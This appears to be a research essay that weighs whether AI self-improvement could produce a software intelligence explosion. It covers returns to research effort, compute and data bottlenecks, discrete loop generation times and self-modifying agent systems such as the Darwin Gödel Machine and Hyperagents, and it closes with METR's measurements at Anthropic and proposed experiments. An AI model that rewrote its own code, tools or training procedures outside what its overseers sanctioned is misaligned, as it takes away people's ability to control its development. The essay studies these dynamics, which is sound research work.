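Davidson defines r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software here means how much AI work a given set of chips can do. When it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who can improve software further, but the easy improvements also run out. The value of r shows which effect is stronger.

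Suppose that AI does all the research and that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If r is 2, each doubling of software takes about 1.4 times as much effort as the one before. There are twice as many researchers by then, so it takes only 71% as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much effort as the last and therefore twice as long. In general, each doubling takes

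2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. When r is exactly 1, the doubling time never changes and growth is exponential.

Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the equation behind such models:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, L is research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, shows how much extra researchers add when some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β shows how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI supplies all the labour, L equals the computing power C multiplied by A, so

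dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Growth is faster than exponential when λ is larger than β. Davidson uses r for the ratio λ/β, while Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both are above 1 under that condition, but their values aren't interchangeable. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, Davidson's r is 1.5 and Ord's is 1.2.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a factory owner who doubles every input can at least double output, but a second copy of the same research paper is worth almost nothing. A million copies of one selective model, all ignoring the same subjects, would probably duplicate more work than a varied group of researchers, which would lower the duplication term λ and therefore r.

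Published estimates of r are mostly above 1, though not by much. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Ho and Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. By the formula above, each doubling of software would take between 89% and 72% as long as the one before. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

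Those estimates come from years when computing power grew along with research effort, but a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth. In his 2026 article for Forethought, Davidson allows that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training runs stopped growing, which would halve r. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 would then become 0.6 to 0.95, and because r would be below 1, progress would slow down instead of accelerating. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes a larger correction by assuming that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research output, so that doubling the labour alone raises output by only 26%. That cuts the effective returns to about a third of the original estimates, which is also below 1.

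Scarce knowledge could lower r too, because a self-improving system can't go on gaining from better selection of human writing, as developers have.

The standard model also measures efficiency rather than intelligence, and Ord suggests that "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency from capability and treats research as a range of tasks in which slow progress on some limits progress overall. Better efficiency gets more AI work from each chip, while better capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If a research task requires knowledge that the AI doesn't have, more copies of the AI won't help with it.

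### Recalcitrance

Knowledge has a more definite role in Nick Bostrom's formula for the growth of intelligence, which divides optimisation power by recalcitrance (the difficulty of further improvement). Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, explains that Bostrom distinguishes improvements in a system's content from changes to its core algorithms. A system trained on a small database might improve greatly by taking in the Library of Congress. Bostrom treats such gaps in knowledge as a reason to expect low recalcitrance, because the knowledge already exists and a machine can read it quickly.

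Thorstad replies that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it. Language models have since done much of this reading. They gained a great deal from it, as Bostrom expected, but it didn't make them superintelligent. Once a system has read everything, further knowledge has to come from discovery, and recalcitrance probably rises.

How recalcitrance changes with intelligence determines how intelligence grows. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) assumes that optimisation power rises linearly with intelligence, because the system works on itself. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises linearly, the two increases eventually cancel out, and intelligence grows by about the same amount each year. In Bostrom's most dramatic model, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Intelligence then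 doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

Bostrom based his claim of falling recalcitrance on Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer hardware capacity, which he assumed had taken roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the doubling took far more effort over time, because the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather prediction. The evidence about research effort is strong, but the chess example depends on the scale. Ord notes that chess ratings measure playing strength on a logarithmic scale, so a linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

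### What a scarce input does

Neither r nor recalcitrance shows what happens when AI labour becomes abundant but something else does not. Economists often use this formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other:

Y = [aD^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As an illustration, let the pace of progress Y depend on real-world data D and AI labour L. The weight a sets how much each input matters, and ρ sets how easily one replaces the other. Suppose a is 0.5 and D stays at 1 while L grows.

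| AI labour | Pace if ρ = −1 | Pace if ρ = −0.25 | Pace as ρ reaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 10.9 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 14.1 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | No cap |

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the pace approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). With ρ at −1, the first hundredfold increase in AI labour nearly doubles the pace, and further increases add almost nothing. Progress continues at this capped pace, but it eventually slows if ideas keep getting harder to find.

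The cap rises in proportion to D. A learning algorithm that got ten times as much out of the same data would in effect raise D from 1 to 10, and with ρ at −1 the cap would rise from 2 to 20. Davidson's case depends on the loop making such gains in sample efficiency. But Reed worries about jobs that have left no usable records. If nobody has recorded a skill at all, D is zero, and multiplying it by ten leaves it at zero. With ρ negative, the pace is then also zero, however much labour there is.

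D may not belong in the equation for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats data as an input to AI capabilities, while experiments and AI labour produce better algorithms. In that model, a shortage of hospital data would hold back medical AI but not the self-improvement loop, unless AI research needed the same skills.

### The dispute over computing power

Most published versions of this argument use computing power as the scarce input, because AI research needs experiments and experiments need chips. Epoch AI borrowed a ρ of about −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculates that this value would limit software progress to about six times its present speed, even with unlimited AI researchers. Economists' estimates for other industries run from about −1.2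 to −0.15, which gives limits of roughly 2 to 100 times the present speed.

Davidson thinks these figures make computing power look scarcer than it is. In the studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates from longer periods are nearer zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to make better use of whatever is plentiful. He finds a limit below a tenfold acceleration implausible, since good researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop the unpromising ones early. His own range is −0.2 to 0, which would allow at least a 32-fold acceleration.

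Davidson also objects that computing power is the wrong input to hold fixed, because more efficient algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count. Davidson answers that the world's capacity to run such experiments has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is good evidence against a very strict limit, although the number of researchers and the total supply of chips grew over the same years and may have made up for the fall.

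In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure directly how well staff and computing can substitute for each other. They collected 27 observations of staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They used these to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 if a scarce input sets a limit and above 1 if it doesn't.

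Whitfill and Wu's estimate depends on whether they count computing or experiments near the size of the leading models. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. But the leading models grew so fast that a single experiment near their size became more expensive, even relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu count those experiments instead, the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

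The lower estimate has a serious weakness because Whitfill and Wu took a ratio from one news report of how OpenAI divided its computing budget in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year. That amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The figures don't settle the dispute, and Davidson himself is uncertain. He gives a 10–40% chance that, despite limited computing power, better software alone could multiply effective training computation at least 100,000-fold within a year.

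None of these estimates covers real-world data, which may be harder to replace than computing power. Davidson mentions an idea he credits to Ryan Greenblatt, that an unlimited number of AIs could simulate an experiment by doing the neural network's arithmetic in their heads. This is wildly impractical, but it shows that thinking can in principle replace chips. However, AIs can't work out the result of an observation if it doesn't follow from anything they already know, so for that kind of knowledge ρ could be well below Davidson's range.

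### How short a turn of the loop can get

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, with each small gain immediately helping to produce the next. Ord objects that a real loop proceeds in steps, because a successor can't contribute until it has finished training. The generation time is the time one full loop takes.

Many growth models predict a singularity, a date at which capability would become infinite. Modellers don't expect this to happen, but treat the curve as a good description of some period before that date. Ord shows that a loop with discrete steps reaches a singularity only if capability grows without limit and infinitely many steps fit into a finite time. For example, steps of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on add up to 4 years. Steps of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, so their total grows without limit. If the steps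 never get shorter than some minimum, a singularity is impossible, however large the gain from each step.

Real-world data can set such a minimum. If each successor needed a new four-month round of recordings, like the one Davidson proposes for learning jobs, the loop could run at most three times a year.

Three turns a year could still be extremely fast. Capability would grow eightfold a year if each turn doubled it, and a thousandfold if each turn multiplied it by ten. If each turn added a fixed amount, growth would be linear. A minimum generation time therefore prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it doesn't determine how fast capability grows. Ord warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, since it would bring a decade of progress every year.

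The minimum applies only if every turn has to wait for new data. An AI company could improve its algorithms many times between deliveries, using the data it already had. Ord thinks very short loops probably run out of gains quickly when the rest of the system stays the same. His example is an agent that repeatedly rewrites the software around it while the underlying model doesn't change. How far a company gets between deliveries depends on how much it can still learn from old data, which again depends on sample efficiency.

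Ord finds it plausible that growth in an intelligence explosion would speed up as AI replaced slow human steps, settle into a fast exponential once the steps couldn't get any shorter, and finally level off. He lists several limits that might cause it to level off, including training data that lacks information people can't easily put into words.

His result also weakens forecasts based on r. In the standard model, any r above 1 leads to a singularity. In a loop with discrete steps, the outcome depends on how the gains and the generation time change over the whole future, so researchers can't determine it by measuring the returns over a few years. If growth were 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would be faster than exponential but wouldn't approach a singularity.

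### What a perfect reasoner still has to observe

Benthall reaches a stronger conclusion about data by considering prediction, which he regards as an essential part of intelligence. He models a predictor with Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after seeing data. It combines the prior, which is how likely the hypothesis seemed beforehand, with how well the hypothesis predicts the data. Benthall considers four ways to improve a predictor that uses this rule. It can calculate more accurately until the calculation is perfect, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its prior by reasoning, because the prior is by definition set before it learns anything. Its data can improve without limit, but only through contact with the thing it predicts. Benthall concludes that changing algorithms alone won't produce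 an explosion, and that a self-improving system would mainly need faster hardware and better data.

A hypothetical example shows where he is right. Suppose a new drug cures either 50% or 60% of patients, and both rates seem equally likely at first. If the true rate is 60%, a perfect reasoner who sees only whether each patient recovers needs results from about 230 patients, on average, to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of 60%. A less able reasoner might need more, but no reasoner could learn more than the perfect one from the same results. Greater intelligence could help by suggesting a more informative measurement, but somebody would then have to carry it out.

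But Benthall's limits matter only if a system is near them. Present models are far from perfect Bayesian reasoners, and the large past gains in training efficiency came partly from making better use of the same hardware. Algorithms could still have decades' worth of improvement left before they reach those limits.

Benthall's treatment of the prior is also too strict for AI research. A single learner can't reason its way to a better starting point, but a laboratory can train many learners with different built-in assumptions and keep the ones that learn fastest. Researchers found by experiment that the Transformer is a better starting point than earlier networks for many subjects. Those experiments produced data, as his argument requires, but researchers generated it on computers they already had. His argument is therefore much stronger for medicine than for the self-improvement loop.

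### Intelligence as skill at choosing what to test

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, puts a number on how much intelligence can speed up discovery. Luuk works in research at the drug company Pfizer. In his model, an agent has a pool of hypotheses and must spend a fixed time testing each one. Intelligence is the skill of choosing which to test, written β. With probability β the agent picks the best productive hypothesis, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction p of the pool is productive, the chance that the next test succeeds is

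β + (1 − β)p

Compare a very skilled agent, with β at 0.9, and an ordinary one, with β at 0.1. The skilled agent finds its next productive hypothesis faster by a factor of

(0.9 + 0.1p) / (0.1 + 0.9p)

| Share of hypotheses that are productive | Speed-up from greater skill |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 4.8 times |
| 1% | 8.3 times |
| Approaching zero | 9 times |

Skill helps little when half of all guesses succeed. It helps more when good hypotheses are rare, but in this comparison the advantage is at most ninefold (0.9/0.1). Luuk argues that people who expect a sudden explosion face a dilemma, because intelligence gives a large advantage only in fields with a lot of fruitless searching to avoid. In physical science, each test in those fields is often slow.

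He checked the formula with simulations in which confirming one hypothesis could make others testable. With quick digital tests, the ordinary agent took 90.3 units of time to make every discovery available to it, and the skilled one took 10.5. When each test took 100 times as long, they took 8,753 and 979 units. The skilled agent was almost nine times as fast in both cases. When ten important steps required waiting for permission, it was only 2.8 times as fast in the digital case, because the quick tests left little wasted time to save.

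The ceiling depends almost entirely on the numbers put into the model. An ordinary agent with a β of 0.1 picks the best hypothesis a tenth of the time, even if only one in a million is productive. Real researchers probably choose worse as problems get harder. If their β on some problem were 0.001, the ceiling would be 900. If they could only guess, there would be no ceiling. The skilled agent would then be 90 times as fast when 1% of hypotheses were productive, and 9,000 times as fast when 0.01% were. Luuk's claim that the ceiling doesn't depend on difficulty is true only because he holds β fixed as difficulty changes.

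Luuk also assumes that greater intelligence never shortens a test. If the skilled agent's tests took a tenth as long, its 8.3-fold advantage would become 83-fold. He acknowledges that better instruments could shorten tests, but notes that somebody must first build and check them. In his model, each test gives a yes-or-no result for one hypothesis. He argues that richer results would bring only a constant gain, which the ceiling already covers. That argument is reasonable for the wasted tests, but an experiment that confirmed five hypotheses at once would also reduce the number of productive tests, which his model treats as a minimum.

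The simulations are only weak evidence of how much prior knowledge matters. Luuk writes that even a very skilled agent takes longer when it starts with less knowledge. Yet in the digital simulation without compulsory waits, the skilled agent started with 10% of the knowledge and finished in 10.5 units, while in two other simulations with equally quick tests, it started with 70% and took 12.2 and 13.1 units. Other settings also differed between these runs, and each run ended when the agent could discover nothing more, not when it reached a particular level. Luuk says that less knowledge did slow progress in a controlled comparison, but he doesn't give the figures.

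The model is still useful without its ceiling because it shows that the pace of progress depends on how long each test takes. Choosing well eliminates wasted tests but not necessary ones. Luuk accepts that purely digital work can escape this limit, and much of AI research is digital. If each test in his digital simulation were a five-minute experiment on a small model, the skilled agent would finish in under an hour. If each were a month-long training run, the skilled agent would need ten and a half months and the ordinary agent seven and a half years.

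## What AI systems doing AI research show

Luuk's model implies that a self-improvement loop could run very quickly if every test took place on a computer. Since 2025, several AI systems have run loops of this kind on parts of AI research. The best-known ones all started with language models already trained on a very wide range of text.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves computer programs by a process modelled on natural selection. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to the same problem. A language model alters some of the better ones, an evaluator scores the new versions, and the process repeats. Near-copies of one early success could easily take over the population. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains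 that AlphaEvolve can guard against this by evolving several populations separately, or by keeping programs that differ in length and complexity.

The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre schedules, circuit designs and routines for multiplying matrices among the things AlphaEvolve has improved. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, so a faster routine lets the same chips do more training. AlphaEvolve therefore contributes to the self-improvement loop. But its language model doesn't learn from the search, and the user normally supplies the evaluator.

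People supply much of the specialised knowledge too. A programmer gives AlphaEvolve a first version of the program and instructions based on expert advice. In mathematics, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The language model's broad knowledge evidently didn't include everything the search needed. Lenat's daily judging similarly guided Eurisko.

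### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

The system starts with a single coding agent, a language model plus the code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent studies records of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The modified copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit programs.

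After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a test that covers several programming languages, it had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to manage long inputs, and a step for reviewing proposed solutions.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two restricted versions, and both did worse. In one, the original agent made every change, so improved agents never modified others. Its weaker results suggest that the gains fed back into self-improvement. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on its most recent agent. This hurt its results because older agents sometimes led to improvements much later. It is a small example of selectivity slowing self-improvement, although the system was discarding its own earlier designs rather than knowledge of other subjects.

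The underlying language model never changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the modifications, using knowledge from pretraining. The rules for choosing agents and maintaining the archive were also fixed. Zhang and colleagues note that the agents could in principle rewrite the programs that train new models, but left this for later because it takes so much computation. Their results are therefore evidence about a loop that improves the tools of an existing model, the kind Ord expects to run out of gains quickly.

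### Absolute Zero and its starting model

*Absolute Zero* (2025) does change the model. The model sets itself programming puzzles and learns from trying to solve them, which is narrower than the subtitle, "Reinforced Self-play Reasoning with Zero Data", sounds. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and an output. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. A computer runs each proposed program, rejects those that fail or give inconsistent results, and supplies the correct answer.

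"Zero data" describes only this stage of training. The published algorithm requires a "Pretrained base LLM", which also produces the puzzles that start the process. This model has already learned about programming from human writing before it sets itself any puzzles. AlphaGo Zero's network started with no knowledge of Go, so *Absolute Zero* is much weaker evidence that a system can do without human knowledge.

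| System | What it improved | What stayed fixed | Where its prior knowledge came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs for one problem at a time | The language models and the evaluator | Pretrained language models and human experts |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The tools and working methods of coding agents | The language model and the rules of the search | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Absolute Zero | The parameters of a language model | The types of puzzle and the training procedure | A pretrained base model |

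None of the three systems improved the algorithm a model uses to learn from data, which Davidson's case depends on. They show that parts of the loop work, but they don't test whether the loop can find a better learning algorithm.

### Later systems

Several later systems change something that the Darwin Gödel Machine left fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which measures how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This addresses a weakness in the earlier system, which was built on the assumption that an agent with a better coding score would also be better at improving itself. Live-SWE-Agent, from late 2025, rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

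Hyperagents (2026) goes further by letting the system edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), this brought gains in more than one subject. The project in *No Second Run* came closer to a full loop, but people remained part of it.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* also notes that nobody had a feasible version of the Gödel machine until powerful language-model agents appeared, about two decades after Schmidhuber proposed it. This is probably the best historical evidence here for the value of broad training, since a good idea for self-improvement made almost no progress without it. But language models supplied a lot of programming skill as well as knowledge of other subjects, and the programming skill alone may have been enough to make the idea feasible.

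### Measurements at Anthropic

AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated who led each piece of work, so the estimate is only as accurate as their ratings.

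In an earlier attempt to assess automated research, Anthropic relied on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR also objected that the company had overlooked in its argument that AI could speed research up substantially before automating all of it.

The best independent evidence on that possibility is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast as its progress between March 2024 and October 2025, a result that helped change Patel's mind. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews.

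Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate comes from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

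METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI would be making research about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A single rise in speed, even a large one, doesn't establish that the speed will keep rising. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If a shortage of knowledge were about to stop the loop, METR might have noticed it, but it would not have noticed a shortage that matters only after several new techniques.

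In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, the blogger nostalgebraist responds to METR's report by suggesting another explanation for the speed-up. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025. If each company sped up once, Anthropic may have got the benefits of the same training method later. METR itself thinks factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025, so both explanations can be partly right. The distinction matters because a new training method gives one lasting increase in speed, whereas an intelligence explosion needs one increase to help cause the next.

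Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it applies better to AI research than to management or medicine. The evidence doesn't establish whether a model that improves at research also improves at distant subjects.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published figures for how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model gives some probability p to "chocolate" as the next token. Its loss on that token is

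−ln p

and averaging this over all the tokens gives the model's loss, or log-perplexity. A lower number means better predictions.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Because the loss is a logarithm, this means the probability a model typically gives to the correct token rose at about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines. METR gives a range of roughly four to ten, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

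The figures are weak evidence about breadth because OpenAI measured the loss on its own code. A model could improve on this test by learning more about software, without improving in biology or law. The test is more relevant to whether AI can help build AI, since that work involves a lot of similar code.

Pachocki's explanation of progress is more favourable to broad training. He writes that most AI methods draw on intelligence that comes from "training a compressor", which is equivalent to a predictor, on a very large body of data. This is informed testimony that the amount of data matters. But a large dataset isn't necessarily varied, and his figures can't be used to separate the effects of size and variety.

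Loss figures also leave out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining. The reverse seems to have happened in 2026, when the loss changed suddenly but broad capability indexes, Techkoll reports, did not. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, so the loss and the indexes can move separately.

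Some of the apparent acceleration may be OpenAI catching up. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of human research at once. Mowshowitz also reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he says OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly.

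### Two forecasts

These measurements have changed some forecasts. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published an update in which every author expected that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

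That evidence supports the forecast about AI researchers much more directly than the forecast about all tasks, which also requires AI to learn many unrelated kinds of work within a year or so.

In his November debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. His predictions for 2027 about video games and laundry show that he isn't pessimistic about particular skills. If skills transferred poorly and many jobs needed their own data, one would expect a gap of more than a decade between those achievements and full automation. Delays in building robots and chips could also explain the gap.

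Records of AI use inside companies give some support to the slower view. Researchers often measure AI by its task horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, in human working time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the horizon on METR's tasks has been doubling about every four months. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections from benchmark scores with data on real work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found internally, and 41 times as long as Google's.

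If Naam is right, ability on tidy tasks doesn't fully carry over even to work at an AI company, where developers have strong reasons to make their models useful. This counts against the idea that strong benchmark results will quickly carry over to the whole economy. It is weaker evidence against a software intelligence explosion, because people or other agents can combine many short tasks into a lot of research. The comparison may also reflect which tasks employees choose to give to AI.

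### The missing comparison

All these research systems used broadly trained models, so we can't tell from their success how a more narrowly trained model would have done. AI companies sell the same model to programmers, lawyers and students, so they would probably train it broadly even if history and medicine contributed nothing to AI research. Still, research has sped up at a company that pays for broad pretraining, which weakens the claim that acquiring broad knowledge makes the loop too slow.

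Testing whether breadth is necessary would require two systems that are equally capable at AI research but trained on different numbers of subjects. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The experiments that filtered a subject out of pretraining show that matched models are feasible, but they tested the models on exams, not on research.

The narrow system's training data would cover everyday language, programming, mathematics and AI research, and omit most other subjects. It would need extra text on the subjects it kept, or it would also have less training data than the broad system. There may not be enough such text. Repeating the same text too often would make the model worse, and text written by a broadly trained model could bring some of that model's wider knowledge into the narrow system.

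The experimenters would then train both systems until they did equally well at ordinary research tasks, such as tracing a fault in a training run or improving a small model with fixed resources. Any difference in the computation needed to reach that point would be one measure of how much breadth helps. The narrow system might need less, because it would not train on subjects it never uses. In small models, Patel and Han found that the separate effects of data and model design, added together, explained 88% of the variation in test scores. This suggests that researchers could use one model design for both systems without giving either a large hidden advantage.

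Each system would then run the self-improvement loop for several rounds on the same number of chips. The later rounds matter most, because the argument for a stall is about what happens once the familiar improvements run out. If the narrow system kept pace, AI research would not need broad knowledge over the range tested. If it started level and then fell behind, broad knowledge would help in a way that ordinary tests miss. A third system, narrow but with access to a search engine, would show whether looking things up is an adequate substitute for having learned them. Each system would need several runs, since a single lucky discovery could decide the result.

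A test using past discoveries would be quicker. Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise step by step, are based on an idea from the physics of systems out of equilibrium. Researchers could remove every mention of diffusion models from the training data of two systems, also remove physics from the data of one, and measure how much computation each system needed to rediscover the method. They would have to repeat the test with many techniques that have no known source outside the field, because testing only famous borrowings would bias the results towards breadth.

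Researchers could already run a cheap version of this experiment, because the language model in AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine is a replaceable part. They could swap in a narrower model and keep everything else the same. Instead of AlphaEvolve, they could use *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind that can run on open-weight models. It equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. But if the narrower model matched the broader one on coding problems, that would reveal little about research that depends on distant ideas, and a very small model might fail simply because it couldn't edit a program reliably.

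A leading company could afford a larger test. Training two models of the 801 model's size would take about 4 × 10²³ operations, less than a thousandth of what a leading pretraining run uses. Running the loops would take more compute, and it isn't clear that models of that size could do enough original research for the comparison to be informative.
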